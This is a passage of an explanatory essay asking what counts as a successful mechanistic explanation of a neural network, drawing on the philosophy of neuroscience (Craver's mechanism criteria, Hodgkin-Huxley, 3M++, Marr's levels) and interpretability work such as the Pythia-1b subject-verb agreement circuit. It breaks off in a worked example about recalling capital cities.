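# What counts as a successful mechanistic explanation of a neural network, and whether neuroscience supplies the criteria

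## Explaining a network by its parts: the problem and the tools

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a trained neural network's behaviour by its internal parts and their interactions. Researchers have found neurons that respond to particular concepts, and small groups of components that carry out a grammatical rule. They disagree about when such a finding counts as an explanation and what result would show a proposed explanation to be wrong. Neuroscientists have argued over the same questions about brains for decades, and some interpretability researchers now look to them for standards.

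### What a trained network contains

A neural network is a calculation that turns input numbers into output numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. The weights start random, and a training program adjusts them little by little to reduce the network's errors on a large set of examples. After training, the weights stay fixed. The activations of a part of the network are the numbers it produces on a given input, so they change with the input. A neuron is a single position in a layer, and its activation is one number.

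Most current work concerns transformer language models. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes how they work. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Each layer adds to that list twice, once through attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and once through an MLP layer, a block of neurons that processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

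A sentence beginning "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", not "is", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studies how Pythia-1b, a small open language model, gets this right. Each of the model's 16 layers has 8 attention heads and 8,192 MLP neurons, which makes about 131,000 neurons in all. Somewhere among these components, the model has to register that "keys" is plural, carry that information past "to the cabinet", and raise the probability of the plural verb.

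Anyone can download Pythia-1b's weights and compute every activation on any sentence. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that such a complete description still gives no understanding. Fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn to follow that code, but nobody can explain in comparable terms how the trained network tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording argue that understanding needs a compact description, which some skills may not have. For example, three rules are enough to never lose at tic-tac-toe, but no known short list of rules gives unbeatable play at Go. They advise studying how networks learn instead of what the trained networks have learned.

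The argument is stronger against a summary of a whole network than against an account of one behaviour. English agreement follows a short rule, so a network's way of following it might have a short description too. For the same reason, success on agreement is weak evidence about harder cases. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey by researchers from many laboratories, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) criticise "streetlight interpretability", in which researchers have picked tasks that are simple to define and study, making the general problem look easier than it is.

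A network's weights can be readable. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent wrote the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout, without any training. Other agents then translated those weights back into Python code without running the network, and found that the network ignores the bricks. The first agent had set only 4% of the weights, whereas ordinary training sets nearly all of them. Much of the difficulty of reading weights therefore seems to come from the way training spreads a computation across them.

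### Describing, predicting and explaining

Philosophers use the word explanandum for the behaviour or capacity that an explanation has to account for. In the example, it is Pythia-1b's tendency to give the agreeing verb form the higher probability. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to specify the explanandum precisely enough to settle what kind of organisation the explanation must capture. The specification should include the range of inputs, because an account of agreement across "to the cabinet" may fail for other sentences.

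By the end of its training, Pythia-1b chose the correct verb form for both members of 94.8% of test pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". A person who knows English grammar can predict most of these choices without knowing how the model works inside. An explanation has to describe what happens between input and output, which neither the score nor the rules of grammar do.

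The training history that Yao and colleagues reconstructed shows that a model's internal mechanism can change substantially while its performance barely changes. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, the model already scored 99.0%, and two attention heads in layer 15 carried nearly all the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important one, and it stayed so. The model's score declined only slightly during this change.

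Prediction still matters as a test. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals. Pythia-1b's remaining errors show why the predictions need to come from knowledge of the mechanisms. These errors occur when the intervening noun differs in number from the subject. English grammar gives no reason to expect them, but a good account of the mechanism should.

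### The tools

**Probes.** A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from a network's activations. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) trained probes on BERT, a 12-layer language model that fills in missing words. Each probe took the 768 numbers that represent a word at a given layer and classified the word as singular or plural. For visible nouns and verbs, the probes removed nearly all uncertainty about whether a word was singular or plural, at every layer. This result shows that activations differ in a regular way between singular and plural words, but not whether anything later in the network depends on that difference.

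Almost every dispute about interpretability involves this gap between the information present in a network and the information the network uses. Lasri and colleagues call an encoding "functional" if the model relies on it and "spurious" if a probe can read it but the model does not use it. To test which kind BERT's encoding of grammatical number was, they removed from the activations the direction along which a probe separated singular from plural, trained a new probe on the remainder, and repeated this until no linear probe could tell the two apart. BERT's accuracy at agreement fell. It did not fall when they erased from the nouns the directions they had found for verbs, so the drop depended on which directions were removed.

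Models can also fail to use other information that probes read from them. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) reports that a probe could read phrase boundaries from a language model that did not use them to predict words. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer identified the correct answer in 74% of the trials that the model answered wrongly. Hu and colleagues point to a parallel in human vision. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it.

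**Ablation.** To ablate a component is to remove or neutralise it and see how the behaviour changes. Yao and colleagues took the layer-13 head and replaced its activations with their average over many sentences, which wipes out whatever the head conveys about the sentence at hand. They measured the effect by the agreement gap *G*, the average difference in log probability between the correct verb form and the wrong one. Ablation reduced the gap from 3.48 to 1.15. The share of the gap that disappears is what they call the head's necessity:

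necessity = (*G* normal − *G* ablated) / *G* normal = (3.48 − 1.15) / 3.48 ≈ 67%

So the behaviour depends on the head, but we can't tell from the size of the drop what the head does, because removing a component that every task needs would also produce a large drop. Yao and colleagues, for example, left the model's first MLP layer out of their analysis because ablating it damaged the model too generally. The result also depends on what replaces the component's activations. Rai and colleagues warn that setting activations to zero can put a network into a state it never encountered in training, and the resulting errors may be due more to that unfamiliar state than to the loss of the component.

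**Activation patching** replaces an activation from one run with the corresponding activation from another. Yao and colleagues recorded the model's activations on sentences like "The key to the cabinet" and on their plural counterparts. They then reran the singular sentences with the layer-13 head's activation taken from the plural runs. The agreement gap moved from +3.48 to −1.25, so on average the model now favoured the plural verb after a singular subject. Replacing the subject moves the gap to −3.48, so patching the head covers 68% of that distance. They call this share the head's sufficiency.

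Patching is more specific than ablation, since it pushes the output towards a particular alternative. Sharkey and colleagues note that it misses whatever the two prompts have in common. Both of these sentences call for a verb, so the experiment gives no information about how the model arrives at a verb at all. Hu and colleagues also distinguish causal relevance from causal role. An intervention can show that a component matters while several accounts of what it does still fit the result. Telling these accounts apart requires a hypothesis about the operation the component performs, one that predicts which later quantities should change and which should not.

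A **circuit** is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to its discoverers, carries out a particular task. Yao and colleagues identified a circuit for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b, made up of 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject amplify the signal for number, the layer-13 head carries it to the end of the phrase, and eight neurons there adjust the probabilities of the verb forms. Ablating the whole circuit removes 78% of the agreement gap, and patching it achieves 83% of the full shift. For the wider set of layers from which they drew the circuit, which has about 6,000 times as many neurons, the figures are 83% for ablation and 88% for patching.

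These figures are impressive for so small a set, but they are averages over one family of sentences. Ablation removed 67% of the gap in sentences with nothing between subject and verb, and the circuit failed on sentences with an added adverb. Yao and colleagues made several judgement calls, including hand-picking some neurons, and they say they do not regard the result as the complete mechanism. A second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry part of the signal. A circuit's scores do not establish how much of the behaviour an explanation must cover, or whether a different subset would have scored as well.

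**Sparse autoencoders.** Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes a circuit of neurons hard to read. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, where a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations. Training rewards the autoencoder for two things at once, rebuilding the original activations accurately and using few features at a time. In symbols, it approximates an activation **x** as

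**x** = *f*₁**v**₁ + *f*₂**v**₂ + … + **b** + **ε**

where each **v** is a feature's direction, each *f* is its strength (zero for most features on any given input), **b** is a constant, and **ε** is the error, the part that the autoencoder fails to capture.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applied this to agreement in Pythia-70M, a smaller relative of Pythia-1b. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half. Human raters also found the features easier to interpret than neurons. However, the feature circuits included error terms as nodes, which Marks and colleagues concede makes the comparison with neurons unfair. Removing the errors in the residual stream (the running list of numbers for each token) severely disrupted the model. Being able to describe activations with an autoencoder's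 features doesn't show that the network computes with those features, or that a second autoencoder would find the same ones.

### Why success became a question

Part of the problem is that "mechanistic" has several meanings. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of the term. In the narrow technical sense, it covers only work that uncovers causal mechanisms inside a network. In the broad technical sense, it covers any description of a network's internals. In the two cultural senses, it covers either work from the community that grew up around Olah's research or interpretability research on AI in general.

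A probe for grammatical number is therefore mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not in the narrow one. Some researchers also require a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that most early work in the field would not meet this requirement. The Pythia-1b circuit would not meet it either, because it leaves out the first MLP layer, where the model may construct the signal for number. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026) noted that the field still has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description.

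The other part is testing. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering a network into three steps: decomposing it into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. They treat all three as unsolved. On validation, they write that researchers have commonly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions. They cite convincing interpretations that later proved false, and cases where different methods gave different accounts of the same phenomenon.

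Their survey lists several remedies. A researcher can use the explanation to predict activations or unusual failures, build a replacement part by hand, try the method on a network whose program is already known, or put the explanation to practical use. These tests can measure different things. A hand-built part might produce the right outputs in a different way from the original, and an edit might improve a model's behaviour even if the explanation behind it is wrong. Choosing among the tests requires some view of what an explanation is for.

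Newer work has not settled the matter. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rated four families of methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. None met all three standards. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose an evaluation framework but still consider evaluation an open problem.

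Neuroscience is relevant because it went through a similar sequence earlier. Hu and colleagues recount how neuroscientists first studied single selective cells, such as those that respond to faces, then the joint activity of many cells, and learned from lesions and stimulation that a region can be causally involved in a task without its computation being clear. Network researchers have far better access to their subject than neuroscientists do, yet they still face the difficulties described above, which suggests that missing data was not the only obstacle to explaining brains.

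There are several proposed criteria for a successful explanation. Mechanist philosophers of neuroscience want an explanation to identify the parts and activities whose organisation produces the phenomenon being explained. A multilevel framework adapted from cognitive neuroscience requires accounts at several levels of description, from the task down to the components, and an account of how the levels connect. Under causal abstraction, an explanation is an algorithm, and it succeeds if interventions on the algorithm and the corresponding interventions on the network have matching effects. Advocates of statistical testing want explanations to make claims that could fail, and want those claims checked against comparison networks that lack the proposed mechanism. Others judge an explanation by how useful it is for predicting, controlling or repairing a model. Sceptics doubt that neuroscience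 should supply the criteria.

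## The mechanist standard from the philosophy of neuroscience

Biologists usually count a phenomenon as explained once they have found its mechanism. Around 2000, a group of philosophers known as the new mechanists tried to specify what such an explanation must contain. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes", running from some set-up conditions to an end state. Entities are parts, such as a receptor molecule, and activities are what the parts do, such as binding. To explain how one neuron signals to another, for example, a biologist describes how the first neuron releases molecules that diffuse across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second neuron and change its voltage.

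A complete description of a mechanism has no gaps between its stages. In a diagram of the form A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and the explanation has a gap wherever nobody can say what that activity is. Machamer and colleagues also think it inadequate to list only the parts and how their properties change. For example, an account that names only penicillin and the recovery from pneumonia leaves out what the drug does to cure the disease.

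Carl Craver, one of the three, later asked in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006) what separates a model that explains from one that merely predicts. He gives the example of Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted where the planets would appear without explaining why they move. Similarly, a rooster's body clock predicts the sunrise but doesn't explain it.

Craver argues that explanation takes more than good prediction, because people who know a mechanism can work out what will happen when conditions change. In experiments by the psychologist Daniel Povinelli, chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in its floor. Three of the seven learned to insert the stick at the end farther from the peanut. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap no longer mattered, they kept following the same rule. Craver treats control as a mark of understanding, which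 brings the mechanist standard close to a test of usefulness. But he holds that a useful model still fails as an explanation if the parts it describes don't exist.

### The nerve impulse: equations before mechanism

The inside of a resting neuron is 60 to 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. During a nerve impulse, or action potential, the membrane briefly lets sodium and potassium ions through. The voltage shoots up to about +35 millivolts and then drops below its resting value, and for a short time the cell is harder to excite. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published an equation for this process, based on the giant axon of the squid:

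*I* = *C*ₘ d*V*/d*t* + *G*ₖ*n*⁴(*V* − *V*ₖ) + *G*ₙₐ*m*³*h*(*V* − *V*ₙₐ) + *G*ₗ(*V* − *V*ₗ)

Here *I* is the total current across the membrane and *V* is the voltage, measured from its resting value. The first term is the current that charges the membrane, whose capacitance is *C*ₘ. The other terms are the currents carried by potassium, sodium and all remaining ions (the "leakage"). Each *G* is the membrane's maximum conductance for that term's ions, and the voltage subtracted in each bracket is the one at which their net flow stops. The variables *n*, *m* and *h* change with voltage and time and set how much of the maximum conductance is available.

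From this equation, Hodgkin and Huxley derived the impulse's shape, height, threshold, speed and recovery period, along with several subtler effects. But Craver denies that the equation alone explains the impulse, and so did Hodgkin and Huxley.

Hodgkin and Huxley chose the expressions *n*⁴ and *m*³*h* because they fitted the measured curves, and they said that a single variable could have replaced *m* and *h*. They did have a physical picture in mind, in which sodium could pass only when three particles had moved across the membrane and no blocking particle was in place. If each of the three had moved with probability *m*, and the blocking particle was absent with probability *h*, the chance that sodium could pass was *m*³*h*. But they warned that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism", because equations of a very different form would probably have predicted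 the membrane's behaviour equally well. The neuroscientist Michael Mauk later remarked that lookup tables could have replaced these parts of the model.

Craver adds that one cannot tell from an equation alone which of its variables are causes. The formula for a pendulum can be solved for its length or its period, but only the length is a cause. A causal interpretation requires further evidence, which nobody had for *n*, *m* and *h* in 1952.

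That evidence took decades to arrive. Bertil Hille and Clay Armstrong proposed that ions pass through protein pores with gates that open and shut. According to Hille, prominent scientists at meetings of the Biophysical Society between 1965 and 1973 would ask anyone who said "channel" to declare first that the word had no mechanistic implications. Biochemists eventually isolated the channel proteins and sequenced them. In the textbook model that Craver describes, a change in voltage rotates a charged helix within the sodium channel, which opens the channel, and a ball on the end of a protein chain later plugs it. Craver argues that neuroscientists could not explain why the conductances change as they do until they had such details.

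### How-possibly accounts, sketches and real parts

Craver calls Hodgkin and Huxley's moving particles a **how-possibly** account. It describes parts and activities that could produce the phenomenon, without evidence that they do. A **how-actually** account describes the parts and activities that produce it in the system under study. For instance, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way. How-possibly accounts help researchers lay out the options. **How-plausibly** accounts fall between the two and fit what is known about the system to varying degrees.

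An account can also name real parts and still have gaps, which makes it a **mechanism sketch**. Hodgkin and Huxley knew that the membrane's permeability changes and that the resulting flow of ions produces the impulse. This partly explained the impulse but left the changes in permeability unexplained. Some sketches mark their gaps with question marks. Others cover them with what Craver calls filler terms, such as "activate", "encode", "process" and "represent". These words are harmless unless researchers forget that they are placeholders and are left with only an illusion of understanding. Papers on neural networks use the same words constantly, so the warning applies to them too.

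An ideally complete description, at the other end of the scale, includes every factor relevant to every aspect of the phenomenon. Craver concedes that few if any models come close, and that people couldn't use such a description. How much detail is enough depends on what someone wants explained, but he maintains that whether a particular detail is relevant to that explanation is an objective fact.

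Before researchers can get from a possible mechanism to the actual one, they need a fuller description of the phenomenon. For the nerve impulse, this includes the conditions that prevent it, such as the presence of tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks sodium channels. It also includes how the impulse varies with the cell's diameter, how it behaves under laboratory conditions that never occur in nature, and its by-products. One by-product is the tiny amount of charge that moves within the membrane when sodium channels open. This movement seems to play no role in signalling, but a correct account of the channel has to predict it, and many otherwise adequate accounts would not.

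Craver requires a real part to have a stable cluster of properties, to be detectable by several independent methods, and to be something researchers can use to change other things. It must also exist under the conditions that the explanation is about, not just in a contrived experiment, and make a difference to the phenomenon. Researchers gradually showed that sodium channels meet these criteria by purifying them, recording from single channels, and altering them with drugs and mutations. An attention head, by comparison, is easy to locate and manipulate because engineers built it into the network. There is weaker evidence that a feature is a real part if it shows up in only one sparse autoencoder, since a single method has detected it.

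### Mutual manipulability

A part's relevance needs its own test, because many things inside a system change along with its behaviour without contributing to it. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver proposed **mutual manipulability**. A part's activity is relevant to what the whole system does if changing the part changes the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour of the whole changes the part. If neither manipulation has any effect, the part is irrelevant. Blocking a neuron's sodium channels with a drug removes the sharp rise in voltage during an impulse, and injecting current to trigger an impulse changes the channels' conductance, so the channels meet both conditions.

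Craver used the test to exclude blood flow from the mechanisms of thought. Mental tasks increase blood flow in parts of the brain, but preventing that increase would not stop a person from performing them. If a probe can read information from a network but the network does not use it, that information fails the test in the same way.

*Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) explains a flaw that critics found in the top-down half of the test. Craver required ideal interventions, which affect other things only through their target. But the behaviour of the whole consists in what its parts do, so any manipulation that changes the whole also changes some of the parts directly, rather than through the whole.

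Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited*, defended the idea in a revised form. They treat the phenomenon as a path from an input to an output, and a part belongs to the mechanism if it lies causally between the two. Three kinds of experiment, plus a condition that the experiments match, are together enough to establish this. All four have close counterparts in work on networks, and the attention head in layer 13 of Pythia-1b, described above, can serve as a test case:

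| What researchers must show | Counterpart in a network | The layer-13 head |
|---|---|---|
| With the input present, inhibiting the part alters the output | Ablation | The agreement gap falls from 3.48 to 1.15 |
| Stimulating the part produces the output | Activation patching | Activations from plural sentences move the gap to −1.25, in favour of the plural verb |
| The part is active when the input leads to the output | Recording activations | The head's activations differ between singular and plural sentences |
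| The interventions keep the part to the kind and range of activity it normally shows | Choice of replacement activations | Patching uses activations from real sentences, but the average used for ablation may match no real sentence |

The head does well, with some doubt about the last condition. But the revised test cannot show that a component lies outside the mechanism. Either of a person's two kidneys can regulate the concentration of the blood by itself, so removing one may have no effect even though both belong to the mechanism. Baumgartner and Casini object that if failing the test implies nothing about whether a component belongs, the test can't mark where a mechanism ends, as the original was meant to. They also argue that the revision turns the relation between a whole and its parts into ordinary causation, and they defend a rival theory of their own. The first objection matters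 more for networks, because calling a few components "the circuit" implies that the others are not part of it, and these experiments support only the claim about the components inside it.

### Mapping models onto mechanisms

Much of neuroscience consists of mathematical models, so mechanists needed a rule for deciding when a model explains. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, proposed the **model-to-mechanism mapping** requirement, or 3M. A model explains a phenomenon when:

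- its variables correspond to identifiable components, activities and organisational features of the mechanism that produces, maintains or underlies the phenomenon; and
- the dependencies it posits among those variables, mathematical or otherwise, correspond to causal relations among the mechanism's components.

In 1952 the Hodgkin-Huxley equation met this requirement only in part. Its terms for voltage and for the sodium and potassium currents corresponded to real quantities, but no one could identify anything that *n*, *m* and *h* corresponded to. According to Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, all sides agree that the model is mechanistic once those variables stand for subunits of the ion channels. The same equation can therefore go from describing to explaining without being rewritten.

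Arnon Levy disputes Craver's verdict on the original model in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's achievement?* (2013). He argues that the model leaves out molecular detail on purpose and explains the behaviour of the whole cell as the combined result of many small events. To some extent, Levy and Craver are answering different questions. The equation shows why the voltage rises and falls as it does, given how the conductances change, but not why the conductances change that way, which Craver considers the main thing to explain.

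Mazviita Chirimuuta raises a broader objection in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (2014), arguing that some of the best models in computational neuroscience violate 3M but still explain. One example is the Gabor model of neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. It describes the pattern of light to which a neuron responds best as a patch of stripes that fades towards the edges. The model can be used to predict what would happen if things were different, such as how a neuron would respond to a tilted edge, even though it doesn't map onto any biological machinery. The other example is normalisation, in which a neuron's response is divided by the combined activity of a group of neurons. Many different circuits perform this operation. *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (Ross, 2014) reaches a similar conclusion about a different type of model.

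The Gabor example is the weaker of the two, because Craver already accepts that purely descriptive models can be used to answer some what-if questions. The Hodgkin-Huxley equation could be used to answer many. Normalisation is harder for a mechanist to accommodate, because if many circuits perform the same division with different biological parts, a full account of the parts in one circuit doesn't explain why the operation is so common.

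Cao and Yamins respond by building abstraction into the requirement. They point out that experimenters already ignore most of what happens in a brain when they record only how often neurons fire. Their version, **3M++**, adds two conditions. The first is that the model must be *runnable*, meaning that it must produce the behaviour when given new inputs of the kind the real system receives. This guards against leaving out too much, as in a diagram with one box per brain area, which cannot recognise an object in a photograph.

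The other condition concerns how researchers match a model to a brain. No two monkeys have the same neurons, so neuroscientists who compare them need some rule for translating activity in one brain into activity in the other. For the higher visual areas, they often treat each neuron in one animal as a weighted sum of neurons in the other. Cao and Yamins require that the mapping from a model to a brain be of the same type as the mapping between two brains. With weighted sums, this means

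response of neuron *i* to image *x* ≈ Σⱼ *a*ⱼᵢ × (response of model unit *j* to image *x*)

where the *a*ⱼᵢ are fixed numbers. They regard weighted sums as provisional, to be replaced if data from more animals favour a stricter or looser rule.

Together these conditions exclude some very accurate models. In one study, a seven-layer network learned to reproduce the input-output behaviour of a detailed simulation of a single neuron. The network runs and predicts well, but it doesn't meet the conditions because its layers don't correspond to anything in the cell. The Gabor model meets them because its units correspond to V1 neurons. Networks trained to recognise objects also meet them when researchers use them as models of the visual system. Their later layers predict about half of the variance in the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, and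 their middle layers are the best predictors of responses in an intermediate area. The fair target is below 100%, since one monkey's neurons don't predict another's perfectly either, but Cao and Yamins admit that the networks still fall short of it.

This deals with Chirimuuta's Gabor example and shows that abstraction need not count against a model. Normalisation remains a problem, because matching a model to one system doesn't explain why other systems compute the same thing. Craver has since endorsed a more permissive view of models. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, which he co-wrote with Colaço, Poldrack and others, says that all models abstract and idealise, and that what matters is whether they are accurate about the features the modeller attributes to the system. It also recommends asking how much explanatory information a model conveys rather than whether it explains.

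In interpretability, the trained network is the thing to be explained, and the proposed circuit or algorithm is the model. Runnability would require the account to produce the right verb forms on new sentences by itself. A list of neurons can't do this, but it might if it included rules for what each neuron computes. The mapping condition is harder to transfer. The closest equivalent of two monkeys is two networks trained separately on the same data. If one network's activations match only weighted sums of the other's, an explanation that names individual neurons in one network doesn't apply to the other.

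3M++ also cannot be the whole standard for interpretability. A copy of Pythia-1b would meet it, since the copy runs on every sentence and maps perfectly onto the original, but the copy explains nothing. Cao and Yamins address this by looking for the least detailed description that still performs the task, and by treating intelligibility as a separate requirement. But they warn that real brains may contain nothing like the concise algorithm that the vision scientist David Marr placed between a system's task and its hardware. If the same is true of neural networks, some may have no explanation that is both runnable and easy to follow.

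### What a circuit claim must add

Researchers often speak of a mechanism when they have only found which components matter. van Bree (2023), in *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, calls such findings "premechanistic". Suppose brain stimulation shows that four regions are necessary for language, and recordings show the order in which they activate. These findings give a causal pathway and narrow down where and when the mechanism operates, but they don't show how the neurons within those regions interact to process a sentence. van Bree suggests a check that would also work for artificial networks: stop the process halfway, look at the state of the parts, and use the proposed rules to predict what the system will do next.

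Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies the definition from 2000 to an image classifier. The entities include neurons, filters and circuits. The activities are operations such as convolution, which slides a small filter across the image, and pooling, which merges neighbouring outputs. The set-up conditions are the weights and the input image, and the end state is a probability for each possible label. Rabiza assumes that artificial neurons qualify as entities because they are abstractions of physical hardware, but defers a fuller defence.

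The mechanist standard fits neural networks almost too easily. Researchers studying the nerve impulse were missing an activity, because they did not know what changed the conductances. In a network, anyone can inspect the arithmetic behind every arrow, so a printout of the entire calculation would have no gaps. Researchers still lack a division into parts whose activities make sense of the behaviour. Rabiza therefore devotes most of the effort to finding that division, since single neurons are often poor units.

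Chris Olah and colleagues did the extra work for InceptionV1, an image classifier, in a study that Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses as its main example of research in the style of the life sciences. Olah's team found neurons in the network's third layer that seemed to respond to curves. They grouped the neurons in the first five layers into families by what each neuron responded to, then traced the connections back towards the input. Early filters for simple edges feed neurons for short line segments, which feed neurons for lines and slight curves, which feed the curve detectors. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences can describe what it does.

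The researchers also tested a rival account, that the neurons recognise a set of particular curved objects. The neurons responded to artificial curves whatever their colour or fill, which counts against that account. One of the team then set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following the same design, and it responded to images much as the original did. On its own, the hand-built circuit would show only how a network could detect curves, but it is stronger evidence here because its design came from the original's connections. This is a good mechanistic explanation of curve detection, but it does not yet explain how InceptionV1 recognises a dog, which is a different phenomenon involving many more parts.

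Kästner and Crook's other example shows why the description of the phenomenon should include failures. The image model CLIP labeled an apple as a phone when someone stuck a note reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted this. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and written words, which made the mistake easy to understand and to predict in new cases.

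By these standards, the account of the agreement circuit in Pythia-1b is a mechanism sketch with real parts. It identifies components, gives evidence that they matter, and puts them in order. Verbs such as "amplify" and "carry" begin to describe the components' activities, but they are filler terms unless someone can say what each component computes from its input. A fuller account would have to explain how the head picks out "keys" and not "cabinet". It would also include the first MLP layer and explain the model's remaining errors and the circuit's failure on sentences with an added adverb. None of this follows from the ablation and patching scores, however high they are.

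*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) draws two lessons from the same literature. The first is that interpretability researchers undervalue the study of behaviour. A model's odd cases and patterns of breakdown show what needs explaining and help to rule out candidate mechanisms, much as the by-products of the nerve impulse did. The second is to distinguish the internal signal that carries information from the information it carries, since researchers use "feature" for both. "The network has a feature for plurals" might mean that a certain direction in its activations plays some causal role, or that the network represents plural number, and the two claims need different evidence.

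Williams and colleagues' other lesson is that mechanisms nest inside one another. A neuron's firing is a simple activity in an account of a brain circuit, but a phenomenon with its own mechanism in an account of ion channels. Neither level is more mechanistic than the other. So when sparse autoencoders of different sizes split a network into coarser or finer features, they see no need to assume that one division is the true one. They would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. Craver can agree that the purpose determines which details belong in an explanation, but he would still insist that, whatever the purpose, the parts it names are parts the network really uses.

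## A multilevel framework for AI taken from cognitive neuroscience

The mechanist standard describes what a finished explanation contains, but it does little to help researchers combine a finding about behaviour with one about attention heads. Cognitive neuroscientists, who study how brains produce abilities such as speech and memory, have long used a scheme of levels for this purpose. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) adapted that scheme to neural networks. More recently, Hu and colleagues drew from neuroscience a list of conclusions that researchers tend to reach too early.

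### Marr's levels

The version of the framework that David Marr published in 1982 has three levels for studying a system that processes information. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024), which proposed using Marr's levels at about the same time as Vilas and colleagues did, gives the example of a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds numbers. Its algorithm might be to add decimal digits from the right and carry to the next column, and either gears or silicon chips could implement that.

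The framework's three levels also distinguish claims about grammatical agreement. The claim that a model completes sentences grammatically is computational. The claim that it finds the subject, identifies its number and chooses the matching verb is algorithmic. The claim that particular neurons encode the subject's number is about implementation, as is most of what Yao and colleagues established about Pythia-1b.

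Each level does not fully determine the one below it, since several algorithms can solve one problem and many devices can run one algorithm. Marr and Tomaso Poggio originally proposed four levels in 1976 and called them "nearly independent". Later authors dropped the level between the algorithm and the hardware. Vilas and colleagues bring it back as a level of primitive operations, from which a system assembles its algorithms.

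### Problems the two fields share

Vilas and colleagues think that interpretability researchers are repeating mistakes neuroscientists have already made. One is to treat finding the right components as an explanation. Neuroscientists long knew which brain circuits help process speech, but they understood what each circuit does only after theorists proposed a sequence of computational steps. David Poeppel, one of Vilas's coauthors, helped develop the theory they cite. Vilas and colleagues suspect a similar gap in research on how language models recall facts. Researchers located MLP layers that carry factual information, but editing the facts there did not work as the location had suggested.

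Another problem is choosing how finely to divide a system. Interpretability researchers have often studied single neurons because earlier researchers did. In speech research, theory guided the choice. Theorists had long held that listeners must divide the stream of sound into segments. Guided by this idea, neuroscientists found it useful to ignore the detailed wiring and study rhythms in the activity of large groups of neurons.

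Vilas and colleagues also criticise working upwards from the smallest parts without a prior theory, an approach they associate with Chris Olah's research programme. They compare it to efforts to map all the connections in a brain, which one critic said had "overpromised and underdelivered". A researcher without a stated theory still has to choose which parts to record and which behaviours to test, and the unstated assumptions behind those choices are harder to check. The comparison is only partly fair, because a wiring diagram leaves out the activity that runs through it, while network researchers have both the connections and the activity. But they still face the problem, which Vilas and colleagues also raise, that parts seldom correspond one-to-one with the steps of an algorithm.

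### Recalling a capital city, level by level

Their worked example is a language model that continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris". At the computational level, they separate this behaviour from the capacity behind it, because different capacities can produce the same behaviour. A model that had merely learned to follow any mention of France with "Paris" would pass this test too. They therefore define a fact as a triple (*S*, *R*, *A*) of subject, relation and attribute, such as (France, capital, Paris), and a fact domain *D* as a set of such triples, such as political geography. The task is then:

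- Input: an incomplete fact (*S*, *R*, ⊥), where ⊥ marks the missing attribute
- Output: the completion of that fact that belongs to *D*

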